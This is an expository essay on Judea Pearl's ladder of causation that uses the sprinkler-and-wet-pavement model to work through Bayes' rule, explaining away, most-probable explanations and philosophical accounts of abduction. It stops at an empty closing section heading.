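# Abduction, Prediction and Intervention in Judea Pearl's Ladder of Causation

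## The sprinkler model and the questions it answers

Judea Pearl's ladder of causation classifies questions about cause and effect by the knowledge needed to answer them. Pearl is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a winner of the Turing Award. The ladder has three rungs. Association, the lowest, covers what one observation reveals about something else, such as whether a wet pavement means that it rained. Intervention, the second, covers the results of an action, such as whether the pavement will get wet if someone switches the sprinkler on. Counterfactuals, at the top, concern what would have happened under a different action, given what did happen. For example, if the sprinkler was on and the pavement is wet, one can ask whether the pavement would have been dry with the sprinkler off.

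These questions involve two directions of inference. Abduction is inference from an observed effect back to its probable causes, such as from wet pavement to rain. Prediction from an observation is inference from something seen to whatever else it makes likely, such as from a running sprinkler to wet pavement. Neither has its own rung on the ladder, and Pearl uses both words in more than one sense, so it helps to ask every kind of question about a single example. His favourite, which he has used since the 1980s, is the pavement outside a house.

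The American geneticist Sewall Wright began the practice of drawing causes and effects as a network of arrows. His method, path analysis, gives each arrow a number that measures the direct influence along it. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) dates the method to 1918 and reports that statisticians and other scientists gave it little attention at the time. Economists, sociologists and psychologists adopted it later. Pearl came to networks from artificial intelligence. In the early 1980s he wanted computers to reason with uncertain evidence, from causes to effects and from effects to causes, and in 1985 he named the diagrams that let them do this "Bayesian networks". In 1994 he published a paper on actions with Adnan Darwiche and one on counterfactuals with Alexander Balke. *Turing Award Lecture* (Pearl, 2021), a talk he gave in 2012, credits these two papers and one from 1982 with establishing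 the three levels. His book *Causality* (2000) set out the whole theory. *The Book of Why* (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018) presented it to general readers as a ladder, and in it Pearl admits that he had started the wrong way round, putting probability before causality.

### A graph and five tables

The sprinkler model has five variables: the season, the sprinkler, rain, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. The season is either dry or rainy. It affects the rain and also the sprinkler, which the owner sets according to the season. The sprinkler and rain both wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The opening chapter of *Causality*, *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, uses four seasons. Pearl cut them to two for the Turing lecture, and two are enough here.

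A causal graph consists of variables and of arrows that run from direct causes to effects, with no cycles. For the pavement the arrows are these:

- season → sprinkler → wet → slippery
- season → rain → wet

The missing arrows are assumptions too. There is no arrow from season to slippery, because the season affects how slippery the ground is only through the water on it. *Bayesian Networks*, a handbook article by Pearl and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, notes that one could add such an arrow where frost is possible. There is also no arrow between rain and sprinkler. The graph would need one if the owner switched the sprinkler off whenever it rained.

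Probabilities here are degrees of belief. A conditional probability, P(y|x), is the probability of y for someone who knows x, and it equals the probability of both together divided by the probability of x:

P(y|x) = P(x, y) / P(x)

People often find conditional probabilities easier to judge than joint ones. Few householders could say how often the season is dry while the sprinkler is on, the sky is clear and the pavement is wet and slippery, but most know roughly how often they run the sprinkler in the dry season. The graph shows which judgments to collect. Each variable needs a table with an entry for each combination of its direct causes' values. Pearl gives no figures for the pavement, so the figures below are illustrative.

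| Variable | Direct causes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Season is dry | none | 0.5 |
| Sprinkler is on | season | 0.8 if dry, 0.1 if rainy |
| Rain falls | season | 0.1 if dry, 0.6 if rainy |
| Pavement is wet | sprinkler, rain | 0.99 with both, 0.9 with either alone, 0 with neither |
| Pavement is slippery | wet pavement | 0.8 if wet, 0 if not |

Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

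P(season, sprinkler, rain, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(sprinkler|season) × P(rain|season) × P(wet|sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery|wet)

This product is the factorisation of the joint distribution. The chain rule of probability always allows such a product if each variable's factor is conditioned on all the variables before it in the list. The graph lets us condition each factor on only the variable's direct causes, because once those are known, the other earlier variables give no further information about it. For example, the most probable state is a dry season with the sprinkler on, no rain, and a wet, slippery pavement. Its probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.259.

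The five tables also take fewer numbers than listing the probability of every state directly. Five two-valued variables have 32 possible states, so the list takes 31 numbers (the last follows because the probabilities sum to 1), while the tables take 11. As long as no variable has many direct causes, the tables grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables, while the list doubles with every variable added.

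We can use the tables to find the probabilities for any subset of the variables by summing over the values of the others. The probability that the season is dry, the sprinkler is on and it rains is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04. For the rainy season it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03, so the total probability that the sprinkler is on and it rains is 0.07. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other three combinations of sprinkler and rain.

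| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sprinkler off | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The probability that the pavement is wet is then 0.07 × 0.99 + 0.38 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.663. The probability that it is slippery is 0.8 times that, or 0.531.

In this table, the probability of rain is 0.35 overall but only 0.07 / 0.45, or about 0.16, among the occasions when the sprinkler is on. The sprinkler and rain are associated because the season influences both, although neither affects the other. A common cause that creates an association between two variables is called a confounder. Within either season, knowing whether the sprinkler is on does not change the probability of rain.

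### What an equation adds

The tables alone don't make the arrows causal. *Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pearl, 2019), a section for Russell's textbook, illustrates this with fire and smoke. A network with an arrow from fire to smoke defines a joint distribution through the probability of fire and the probability of smoke given fire. A network with the arrow reversed gives the same distribution if the probability of fire given smoke is calculated with Bayes' rule. The two networks therefore describe the same observations. However, putting out the fire stops the smoke, but clearing the smoke doesn't put out the fire. Pearl therefore recommends choosing an arrow's direction by considering which variable responds to the other, not just whether they are dependent.

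A structural equation makes this notion of response exact by giving a variable's value as a function of its direct causes and background variables. Background variables are unobserved factors that originate outside the model. A structural model is a causal graph with one such equation for every variable. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the other way around.

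In the Turing lecture, Pearl shows why this matters with the example of a weight on a spring. The length Y is twice the weight X, and the weight is 1 kilogram, so Y = 2X and X = 1. A different pair of equations, X = Y/2 and Y = X + 1, has the same solution, so the two pairs are algebraically equivalent. If someone then hangs 3 kilograms on the spring, we find the new length by replacing the equation for X with X = 3. The first pair then gives a length of 6, which is correct, and the second gives 4. Only the first pair contains an equation for how the spring behaves, and that equation still holds when the weight changes.

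For the wet pavement the structural equation is:

wet = (sprinkler on and A) or (rain and B)

A and B are background variables, each true with probability 0.9, independently of one another and of everything else in the model. A might mean that the nozzle points the right way, and B that a shower would be heavy enough to get through the trees. Both have a value every day, even when the sprinkler is off or no rain falls. If B is true on a day without rain, rain would have wet the pavement if it had fallen.

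The table entries follow from the equation. With the sprinkler alone, the pavement is wet when A is true, which has probability 0.9. With rain alone, it is wet when B is true, which also has probability 0.9. With both, the pavement stays dry only if A and B are both false, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so it is wet with probability 0.99. Computer scientists call this arrangement a noisy-OR gate, meaning that each of several causes can produce the effect and each can fail independently.

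Pearl's own version of the equation, in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, adds a term for water from elsewhere, such as a broken pipe, and has a single exception that keeps the pavement dry whatever falls on it, such as a plastic sheet. A sheet would block water from both the sprinkler and the rain, so A and B could no longer be independent. The numerical model leaves out the pipe and the sheet. In it, the pavement is slippery if it is wet and a further background variable is true, and that variable is true with probability 0.8. The sprinkler and the rain each have an equation that depends on the season and a background variable.

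Different equations can produce the same tables. Suppose that one background variable U, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, replaced A and B. With one source of water the pavement gets wet if U is below 0.9, and with two sources if U is below 0.99. The table for the pavement stays the same, so no record of the observed variables, however long, could distinguish the new equation from the old one. But the two equations give different answers about what rain alone would have done on a day when the sprinkler alone wetted the pavement. Under the new equation, U must have been below 0.9 that day, so rain alone would have wetted the pavement with probability 1. Under the equation with A and B, that probability is 0.9.

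### The three rungs

The joint distribution, the graph and the equations describe the same pavement in increasing detail, and each corresponds to a rung of the ladder. Pearl's undated note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* lists the activity, notation and typical questions for each rung. The last column of the table below applies each rung to the pavement.

| Rung | Activity | Notation | Typical questions | On the pavement |
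|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | P(y\|x) | How would seeing X change my belief in Y? What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | The pavement is wet. Did it rain? |
| Intervention | Doing | P(y\|do(x)) | What if I do X? Will aspirin cure my headache? | Will the pavement be wet if I switch the sprinkler on? |
| Counterfactuals | Imagining | P(y_x\|x′, y′) | Was it X that caused Y? What if I had acted differently? | The sprinkler was on and the pavement is wet. Would it be wet had the sprinkler been off? |

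In the second row, do(x) means setting a variable to x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The expression in the third row is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. It refers to both the actual course of events and one that did not happen.

On Pearl's ladder, answering a question on any rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate this with a shop. Sales records are enough to work out how many toothpaste buyers also buy dental floss, but not how floss sales would change if the manager doubled the price of toothpaste, because past price rises happened for other reasons. In a general shortage, for instance, every other shop will have raised its price too. The manager can answer that question by trying the new price. The trial cannot establish whether a particular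 customer who bought at the old price would have bought at double that price, because no one can observe the same customer at the same moment under both prices.

In the pavement example, the joint distribution is enough to answer every question of association, even if we don't know which way the arrows point. Questions of intervention also require the graph. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence of a dry season, but switching it on is not, and only the arrow from season to sprinkler accounts for the difference. Counterfactual questions generally require some knowledge of the equations or the background variables, as the comparison between U and the pair A and B showed. The equations and the probabilities of the background variables together determine the effects of actions and the joint distribution, so they can also answer questions on the two lower rungs.

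In the Turing lecture, Pearl treats the pavement as a miniature Turing test, in which a machine has to give sensible answers on every rung. If the season is dry and the pavement slippery, the machine should answer that the sprinkler is a more likely explanation than rain. If someone proposes to turn the sprinkler on, it should predict a wet pavement without changing its estimate of rain. If the sprinkler is on and the pavement wet, it should conclude that the pavement would have been dry with the sprinkler off, because the season is probably dry. Storing every answer in a list would be impractical. For only ten two-valued variables, Pearl counts roughly 1,000 entries for the probabilities, 1,000 times as many when actions are included, and 1,000 times as many again for counterfactuals, which makes a billion altogether. A structural model removes the need for the list because each answer can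 be calculated from it on demand.

### Where abduction belongs

Abduction is not a rung of the ladder. It can seem like one because two other lists in Pearl's writings also have three entries and use some of the same terms.

One list sorts the questions people can ask of a Bayesian network. *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014), a survey of the field, divides them into associational queries (what to expect of B after observing A), abductive queries (the most plausible explanation for a set of observations) and control queries (what will happen if someone intervenes). The other list gives Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual, which are abduction, action and prediction. He updates the probabilities of the background variables based on what happened, changes the model to fit the imagined action, and calculates the outcome.

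| List | Entries | What the entries are | Place of abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 2014 | associational, abductive, control | kinds of query | the second kind of query |
| Ladder of causation | association, intervention, counterfactuals | classes of question, by the knowledge they require | no entry; diagnosis is a case of association |
| Computing a counterfactual | abduction, action, prediction | steps of one calculation | the first step |

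The lists do not match entry by entry. Abductive queries are second in the survey and intervention is second on the ladder, but diagnosing the cause of a wet pavement does not involve intervening on anything. Control queries, third in the survey, belong on the second rung. The survey's list omits counterfactuals, which Pearl discusses separately near the end. Abduction, action and prediction are three steps in answering a single question on the third rung.

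Pearl and Russell use the terms most clearly, in their example of a pavement. They write that "if the sprinkler is on, then the pavement is probably wet (prediction)", and that seeing someone slip "provides evidence that it is wet (abduction)". Their third term, explaining away, describes how rain becomes less probable when someone who has seen the wet pavement learns that the sprinkler is on. Prediction follows the arrows and abduction goes against them, but mathematically they are the same operation. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* treats both as computing P(y|x), where x is the observations and y is the variable of interest, which requires only a joint distribution. Diagnosis therefore belongs on the first rung of the ladder, where the note on the hierarchy places its example of a symptom and a disease.

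The 2014 survey appears to contradict this. Pearl writes there that answers to associational queries depend only on probabilistic knowledge, whereas abductive and control queries both rely on the causal knowledge in the network. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish calculating a probability from identifying an explanation. The probability of fire given smoke is the same whichever way the arrow points, so calculating it takes no causal knowledge. Calling the fire an explanation of the smoke, rather than the reverse, requires knowing the arrow's direction. The ladder classifies diagnosis by what the calculation requires. However, it places the question of whether rain made the pavement wet on a particular morning on its third rung, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the rain.

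"Prediction" is just as ambiguous. In the opening chapter of *Causality*, it refers to the whole first class of questions, before interventions and counterfactuals, and so includes diagnosis. In the handbook article, it means inference from cause to effect. As the last step of a counterfactual, it means calculating an outcome in a model that the imagined action has already changed, so the result describes something that never happened.

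Abduction appears on two rungs of the ladder, as diagnosis on the first and as a step in calculating counterfactuals on the third, but what we infer can differ between them. Diagnosis usually concerns variables in the graph. For example, we might infer how probable rain and a running sprinkler are, given a wet pavement. The first step of a counterfactual also covers the background variables. Suppose that the sprinkler is on, no rain has fallen and the pavement is wet. We already know the states of the sprinkler and the rain, but we can still infer from the equation for the pavement that A was true on that day.

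## Inferring a cause from an observed effect

A householder who finds the pavement wet may want to know whether the sprinkler ran or rain fell. The tables of the sprinkler model run from cause to effect, so they give the probability of a wet pavement when it rains but not the probability of rain when the pavement is wet. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. The joint probability of a cause and an effect equals P(effect|cause) × P(cause), and it also equals P(cause|effect) × P(effect). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(effect) gives:

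P(cause|effect) = P(effect|cause) × P(cause) / P(effect)

P(cause) is the prior, the probability of the cause before anyone looks at the pavement. P(effect|cause) is the likelihood, which measures how strongly the cause would lead us to expect the effect. The result on the left is the posterior. With P(wet) = 0.6633, the rule gives:

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a wet pavement | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
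| Sprinkler on | 0.45 | 0.914 | 0.620 |
| Rain | 0.35 | 0.918 | 0.484 |

The posteriors add up to more than 1 because the sprinkler can run on a rainy day. Given a wet pavement, the probability of both rain and a running sprinkler is 0.104.

The likelihoods are almost equal, so the sprinkler is the more probable cause only because its prior is higher. To find how far the observation moves the probability of each cause, we compare that cause's likelihood with the probability of the same effect without the cause. The pavement is wet on 91.4% of days when the sprinkler is on and on 45.8% of days when it is off, a ratio of almost exactly two. A wet pavement therefore doubles the odds that the sprinkler is on, from 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 to 1.63, which corresponds to a probability of 0.620.

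Someone who neglects the prior mistakes the likelihood for the answer, an error that psychologists have often found in human judgment. A householder who did this would be 92% sure of rain when the right figure is 48%, and would rank rain slightly ahead of the sprinkler. The prior also matters when habits change. If the owner starts running the sprinkler half as often in each season, water wets the pavement as before, but given a wet pavement, the probability that the sprinkler was on drops to 0.420 and the probability of rain rises to 0.650.

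The evidence can also be an effect of the wetness, such as slipperiness. Pearl and Russell give a formula for the probability that the sprinkler is on given that the pavement is slippery, which sums the product of the tables over all the other variables. In the numerical model this probability is again 0.620. Only a wet pavement can be slippery in that model, so learning that the pavement is slippery establishes that it is wet but gives no further information about the cause.

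### Explaining away

Now suppose the householder knows it is the rainy season. The probability of rain is then 0.6, and the probability that the sprinkler is on is 0.1, independent of the rain.

| Rainy season | Probability | Probability, with the pavement wet |
|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0.54 | 0.4860 |
| Sprinkler and rain | 0.06 | 0.0594 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.04 | 0.0360 |
| Neither | 0.36 | 0 |
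| Total | 1.00 | 0.5814 |

The rows with rain contribute 0.5454 to the wet total of 0.5814, so P(rain|wet) = 0.5454 / 0.5814 = 0.938. If the householder then sees that the sprinkler is on, only the two rows with the sprinkler on remain, and the probability of rain falls to 0.0594 / 0.0954 = 0.623, an effect called explaining away. If the householder instead sees that the sprinkler is off, the probability of rain rises to 1, because the model has no other source of water.

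The wet pavement raised the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.938 because something must have wetted it. A running sprinkler would wet the pavement nearly as reliably as rain, so learning that the sprinkler was on removes nearly all of the increase. A little remains because the sprinkler fails to reach the pavement one time in ten, and in those cases rain must have wetted it. If the sprinkler never missed, the probability of rain would return to exactly 0.6.

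We have to hold the season fixed to see this clearly. When the householder does not know the season, seeing the sprinkler on lowers the probability of rain on a wet day from 0.484 to 0.168, but much of that fall occurs because a running sprinkler is evidence of the dry season, not because the two causes compete. On a wet day, seeing the sprinkler on lowers the probability that the season is rainy from 0.438 to 0.116, which makes rain less probable too. This association through the season exists even when nobody has looked at the pavement, and it disappears when the season is held fixed.

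Pearl's general rule for reading such facts off a causal graph is called d-separation. A path through a common cause, such as the season, carries no information once we know the cause, but a path through a common effect, such as the wet pavement, carries none until we learn the effect or one of its consequences. For example, learning that the pavement is slippery is enough to make rain and the sprinkler dependent.

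Two causes of one effect do not always compete. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, give the exact condition. Take two causes, A and B, that are independent beforehand, and an effect C that has occurred. Confirming A makes B less probable if and only if:

P(C|A and B) × P(C|neither) < P(C|A only) × P(C|B only)

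The condition follows from Bayes' rule. If we know that A is present, observing C multiplies the odds on B by P(C|A and B) / P(C|A only). If we know that A is absent, the multiplier is P(C|B only) / P(C|neither). Explaining away happens when the multiplier is smaller with A than without it, and cross-multiplying gives the inequality. For the pavement, the left side is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Every noisy-OR gate satisfies the condition. The inequality reverses when two causes must act together to produce the effect, but the effect sometimes has another origin. Henrion and Druzdzel's example is smoke, which may come from a fire, which needs both flammable material and a source of ignition, or from something else. Once someone has seen the smoke, finding flammable material can make a source of ignition more probable.

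An unobserved third cause can also reverse the direction. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, constructed a case with these probabilities for the effect:

| | A and B | A only or B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third cause present | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Third cause absent | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Third cause unknown, probability 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

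A explains B away both when the third cause is present, with products of 0.594 and 0.64, and when it is absent, with products of 0 and 0.04. But for someone who does not know whether the third cause is present, the products are 0.297 and 0.25, and confirming A makes B *more* probable. The same paper proves that this reversal cannot happen with noisy-OR gates, so an unchecked broken pipe would not reverse the pavement result if it were one more independent source of water.

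The effect must also have occurred. If the pavement is dry, the probabilities in the inequality become 0.01 with both causes, 0.1 with only one and 1 with neither. The two products are then equal, so in the rainy season the probability of rain on a day with a dry pavement is 0.130 whether or not the sprinkler is on.

In a larger graph, explaining away can happen more than once along a chain. Henrion and Druzdzel describe Harry, who starts sneezing in the house of a new acquaintance. He may have a cold, or there may be a cat to which he is allergic. He then notices small paw prints on the furniture, and later hears a small dog bark next door. With their figures, the probability of a cold rises from 0.08 to 0.52 after the sneeze, falls to about 0.27 after the paw prints, and rises to about 0.45 after the bark. The paw prints make a cat more likely, which explains away the sneeze as evidence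 of a cold. The dog then explains away the paw prints as evidence of a cat, so a cold becomes more likely again.

### Three results called "the explanation"

The posteriors 0.620 and 0.484 treat each cause separately. People who ask for an explanation often want a single account of what happened instead. For the wet pavement, a complete account gives the season, the sprinkler and the rain. Six combinations are possible:

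| Season | Sprinkler | Rain | Probability, given a wet pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | on | no | 0.488 |
| Rainy | off | yes | 0.366 |
| Dry | on | yes | 0.060 |
| Rainy | on | yes | 0.045 |
| Rainy | on | no | 0.027 |
| Dry | off | yes | 0.014 |

The story in the top row is the *most probable explanation*. Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, proposed this criterion because people usually accept a coherent set of beliefs and act on it without attaching a number to each one. The story can still be more likely false than true, as it is here. Pearl recommends reporting both its probability and the runner-up's.

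Choosing the most likely value of each variable separately does not always produce the most likely explanation overall. Pearl's example is a circuit whose output is on only if all three inputs are on. The output is off, and a test has shown that the second input works. The first and third inputs fail independently, with probabilities 0.45 and 0.4. Given the evidence, the probability that the first has failed rises to 0.672, and the probability that the third has failed rises to 0.597. But the probability that both have failed is only 0.268, compared with 0.403 for the first alone and 0.328 for the third alone. Combining the most likely value of each input therefore gives the least likely of the three possible explanations.

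A householder may not care about the season at all. The third kind of result is the most probable setting of a chosen subset of the variables, which computer scientists call the maximum a posteriori hypothesis, or MAP. For the sprinkler and the rain, we add up the rows over the season:

- sprinkler alone: 0.488 + 0.027, or 0.516 before rounding
- rain alone: 0.366 + 0.014 = 0.380
- both: 0.060 + 0.045, or 0.104 before rounding

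The answer agrees with the most probable complete story here, but the two can differ. If the householder's diary divided the dry season into an early and a late half, equally long and alike in every other way, the top row would split into two stories of 0.244 each. The most probable complete story would then be the rainy season with rain and no sprinkler, at 0.366. The most probable setting of the sprinkler and the rain would still be the sprinkler alone, at 0.516, because recording the date more finely doesn't change the probability of any such setting.

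Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, warn against this mistake in fault diagnosis. An engineer wants the most probable combination of working and broken components. Because that is hard to compute, programs often find the most probable setting of all the variables, including the signals passing between components, and keep only the values for the components. As with the divided dry season, those values are usually not the most probable combination.

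All three results are quick to calculate for the pavement example, but not for a network with thousands of variables. Shimony proved in 1994 that the yes-or-no version of one such problem, deciding whether any complete story has a probability above some threshold, is NP-complete. Checking a given story's probability is quick, since it only requires multiplying the table entries. The hard part is searching through exponentially many stories.

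Computing the probability of a single cause is hard for another reason. We have to add up the probabilities of exponentially many stories, rather than search for one. Cooper (1990) showed that updating probabilities in a general network is NP-hard. Roth (1996) showed that the exact calculation is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest counting problems. Littman, Majercik and Pitassi (2001) proved that the yes-or-no version is complete for the class PP. The standard PP problem is to decide whether most of the possible assignments of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfy the formula. PP contains NP, and almost all theorists believe that it is strictly larger.

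The MAP problem for a chosen subset of variables combines both difficulties, because checking even one candidate requires summing over all the variables outside the subset. Park and Darwiche proved that the problem is complete for NP^PP, the class of search problems in which checking a candidate is itself a PP problem. Littman had stated this result without proof in 1999. Park and Darwiche also showed that approximating the answer to within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

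These are worst cases, and the difficulty depends greatly on the shape of the graph. In a polytree, a network with at most one path between any two variables, Pearl showed how to find the most probable explanation by passing messages between neighbouring variables, in time proportional to the size of the network. The method is the one used for updating probabilities, with each sum replaced by a maximum. MAP remains NP-complete even on polytrees, because an algorithm has to finish summing over the unwanted variables before it starts maximising over the others, so it cannot always work through the graph in the most convenient order. The order changes the result in the diary example, where summing over the season first gives the sprinkler 0.516 and taking the maximum first gives it 0.244. The pavement graph is not a polytree, since the season affects the pavement by two routes, but it is small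 enough for this not to matter.

### Abduction in philosophy

All three calculations start from a list of possible causes. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction", used it for the step that produces the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* quotes his definition, "the process of forming explanatory hypotheses", and his claim that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas. The investigator then uses deduction to derive testable consequences from the hypothesis, and induction to judge the hypothesis by how many turn out true.

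Peirce gave abduction a logical form. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course". So there is reason to suspect that A is true. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that this argument cannot produce a new idea, because A already appears in the second premise, so whoever uses the argument must have thought of A beforehand. He also rejected reading the argument as a filter that selects hypotheses worth testing, arguing that infinitely many hypotheses can account for any given fact. This objection is weaker than the first. A hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, so the filter may let through far fewer hypotheses than Frankfurt supposed.

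In a later account, quoted in *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans*, Peirce says we should adopt a hypothesis that is "likely in itself, and renders the facts likely". These are the prior and the likelihood, the two quantities in the numerator of Bayes' rule.

Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean a way of justifying hypotheses. They also call it "inference to the best explanation", Gilbert Harman's 1965 name for it. On Harman's view, we may infer that a hypothesis is true if it explains the evidence better than its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) illustrates this with the discovery of Neptune. Uranus was departing from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, and the astronomers Adams and Leverrier independently concluded that an unseen planet was a better explanation than a failure of the theory.

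Peter Lipton, who defended this kind of inference in a 1991 book, distinguished two senses of "best" explanation. It can mean the likeliest explanation or the loveliest, which is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. An example in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013) shows the difference. A bag holds 99 coins that land heads nine times in ten and one coin that lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin, tosses it and gets tails. The coin is still probably one of the 99, but the result lowered the probability of that hypothesis from 0.99 to 0.917, so it seems odd to offer it as the explanation. The coin biased towards tails would explain the result well, but it was very unlikely to be drawn.

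Chajewska and Halpern therefore score each explanation on its prior and, separately, on its explanatory power, which is the likelihood divided by the overall probability of the evidence. They call one explanation better than another only if it does at least as well on both. For the wet pavement, the sprinkler has the higher prior, 0.45 against 0.35, but rain has slightly more explanatory power, 1.384 against 1.378, so neither counts as better. Multiplying each explanation's two scores gives its posterior again, which is higher for the sprinkler. Keeping the scores separate shows a user why an explanation ranks where it does, but it leaves many comparisons undecided.

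If explanatory merit matters in its own right, the best explanation might deserve a higher probability than Bayes' rule gives it. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Igor Douven's *The Art of Abduction* describes a version of abduction that raises a theory's probability as its explanatory merit increases. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that anyone who adds this extra probability will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

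In the pavement example, suppose a householder plans to give the sprinkler a probability of 0.70, not 0.62, if he finds the pavement wet, because it is the better explanation. Before either of them looks outside, he sells a bookmaker a bet for £62. It pays the bookmaker £100 if the sprinkler was on, but if the pavement is dry, the bet is cancelled and the £62 returned. The householder thinks £62 is fair because his current probability for the sprinkler given a wet pavement is 0.62. The bookmaker also sells him a bet that pays £8 if the pavement is wet, at its fair price of £8 × 0.6633, or £5.31.

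If the pavement is wet, the householder's probability for the sprinkler rises to 0.70, and he is willing to buy back the £100 bet for £70. He loses £8 on the exchange and gets £8 from the side bet, which leaves him down the £5.31 he paid for the side bet. If the pavement is dry, the £100 bet is cancelled and he loses the same £5.31.

Douven has replied that the loss depends on both the updating rule and the householder's willingness to treat each bet as fair in isolation. Someone who foresees his own change of mind can keep the bonus and adopt betting rules under which he declines the series. Douven has also questioned whether avoiding such losses is the right test. In his computer simulations of coin tossing, published in 2013, a rule with a bonus for the best explanation tended to give the coin's true bias a high probability sooner than Bayes' rule did. Bayes' rule, however, minimises the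 expected inaccuracy of the believer's next probabilities, where the expectation is calculated from his present ones. The simulations show that a bonus can help in some settings, but not that it would help a householder whose priors and likelihoods are already correct. In the sprinkler model, 0.62 is the proportion of wet days on which the sprinkler was on, so a householder who says 0.70 is wrong about that proportion.

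Lipton saw no conflict between inference to the best explanation and Bayesian reasoning. People rarely have tables of probabilities, and he suggested that they use explanatory considerations to arrive at the priors and likelihoods that Bayes' rule requires. For example, they can estimate P(wet|rain) by asking how well rain would explain the wet pavement. On this view, inference to the best explanation is a way of applying Bayes' rule, and there is no reason to give a good explanation more probability than the rule assigns it.

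Van Fraassen also objects that the best available explanation may be "the best of a bad lot", because the true one may not have occurred to anybody. This applies to Bayesian networks as much as to Harman's rule, since a network can only assign probabilities to causes already in the model. Suppose that the pavement is wet, the sprinkler is off and no rain has fallen. The numerical model gives this combination a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Henrion and Druzdzel allow for unlisted causes with a "leak" probability, the chance that the effect occurs when every listed cause is absent. A leak of 0.05 barely changes the ordinary diagnosis. The probability that the sprinkler was on falls from 0.620 to 0.608 and the probability of rain from 0.484 to 0.475, with a 2% chance that neither was present. If the pavement is wet without rain or the sprinkler, the model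 now implies that something else wetted it, but a person would still have to think of a specific cause, such as a broken pipe, which is the step Peirce called abduction.

### Whether diagnosis needs causal knowledge

In his 2014 survey, Pearl treats abductive queries as dependent on causal knowledge, yet he places diagnosis on the lowest rung of his ladder. He wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that questions on that rung "require no causal information". The two positions are compatible if calculating a probability requires no causal knowledge but identifying an explanation does.

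We can test the claim about calculation by removing the arrows. If the householder has only a long diary recording whether the sprinkler was on, whether it rained and whether the pavement was wet, she can still count that the sprinkler was on for 62.0% of the wet days. This requires no causal assumptions. A network with an arrow from wet pavement to sprinkler, and arrows from both to rain, would fit the diary perfectly. In that network 0.620 is an entry in a table, so we don't need Bayes' rule to find it. The diary would also show explaining away if it recorded the season, because explaining away is a fact about proportions of days. The most probable combination of any chosen variables can be found by counting too, since it is the one that occurs most often on wet days. The ladder is therefore right about the calculations, and the survey's statement is too strong.

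We need causal knowledge to decide which variables belong in an explanation. Pearl gives the example of a medical test that tells him he is 80% likely to be healthy and 20% likely to have a fatal disease. He then imagines ten equally likely ways of spending his healthy future, such as a trip to the Bahamas. Each story in which he is healthy now has a probability of only 8%, so the most probable complete story is that he has the disease. Pearl avoids this result by including only causes of the evidence in the explanation. Holidays do not cause test results, so they are left out. The same rule excludes slipperiness from the explanation of a wet pavement, and applying it requires the arrows. The rule does not solve the problem of the diary with a divided dry season, because the season is a cause. For such cases Pearl relies on the practical purpose of the question, which can't be derived from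 probabilities or arrows.

We also need the arrows to call the result a cause. A slippery pavement raises the probability of rain from 0.35 to 0.484, just as a wet one does, but nobody would say that it rained because the pavement was slippery. Chajewska and Halpern distinguish explaining a belief from explaining a fact. Wet grass in the morning explains why someone *believes* that it rained in the night, but not why it rained. They criticise the philosopher Gärdenfors, who counted anything that raises the probability of a fact as an explanation of it. By his definition a symptom can explain a disease, though he did not call such explanations causal. Chajewska and Halpern reply that all explanations are causal, and that a symptom explains only the doctor's belief. *Causes and Explanations*, which Halpern wrote with Pearl, likewise concludes that no combination of prior and explanatory power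 can define explanation without causality. The survey's statement is correct if an abductive query asks for a causal explanation. Even then, the arrows identify only what could have wetted the pavement. If there was both rain and a sprinkler that day, it is a counterfactual question which of them was responsible.

Causal knowledge also helps with diagnosis when circumstances change. After the owner halves the use of the sprinkler, the figure of 62.0% from the old diary is out of date. Someone with the causal graph needs to change only the sprinkler's table, because the pavement still responds to water as it did, and Bayes' rule then gives the new figure of 42.0%. In the network with the arrows reversed, the same change alters every table: how often the pavement is wet, how often the sprinkler is on when the pavement is wet, and how often it rains in each case. No one can tell from the old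 diary alone which of its proportions will still hold.

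## Predicting from an observation

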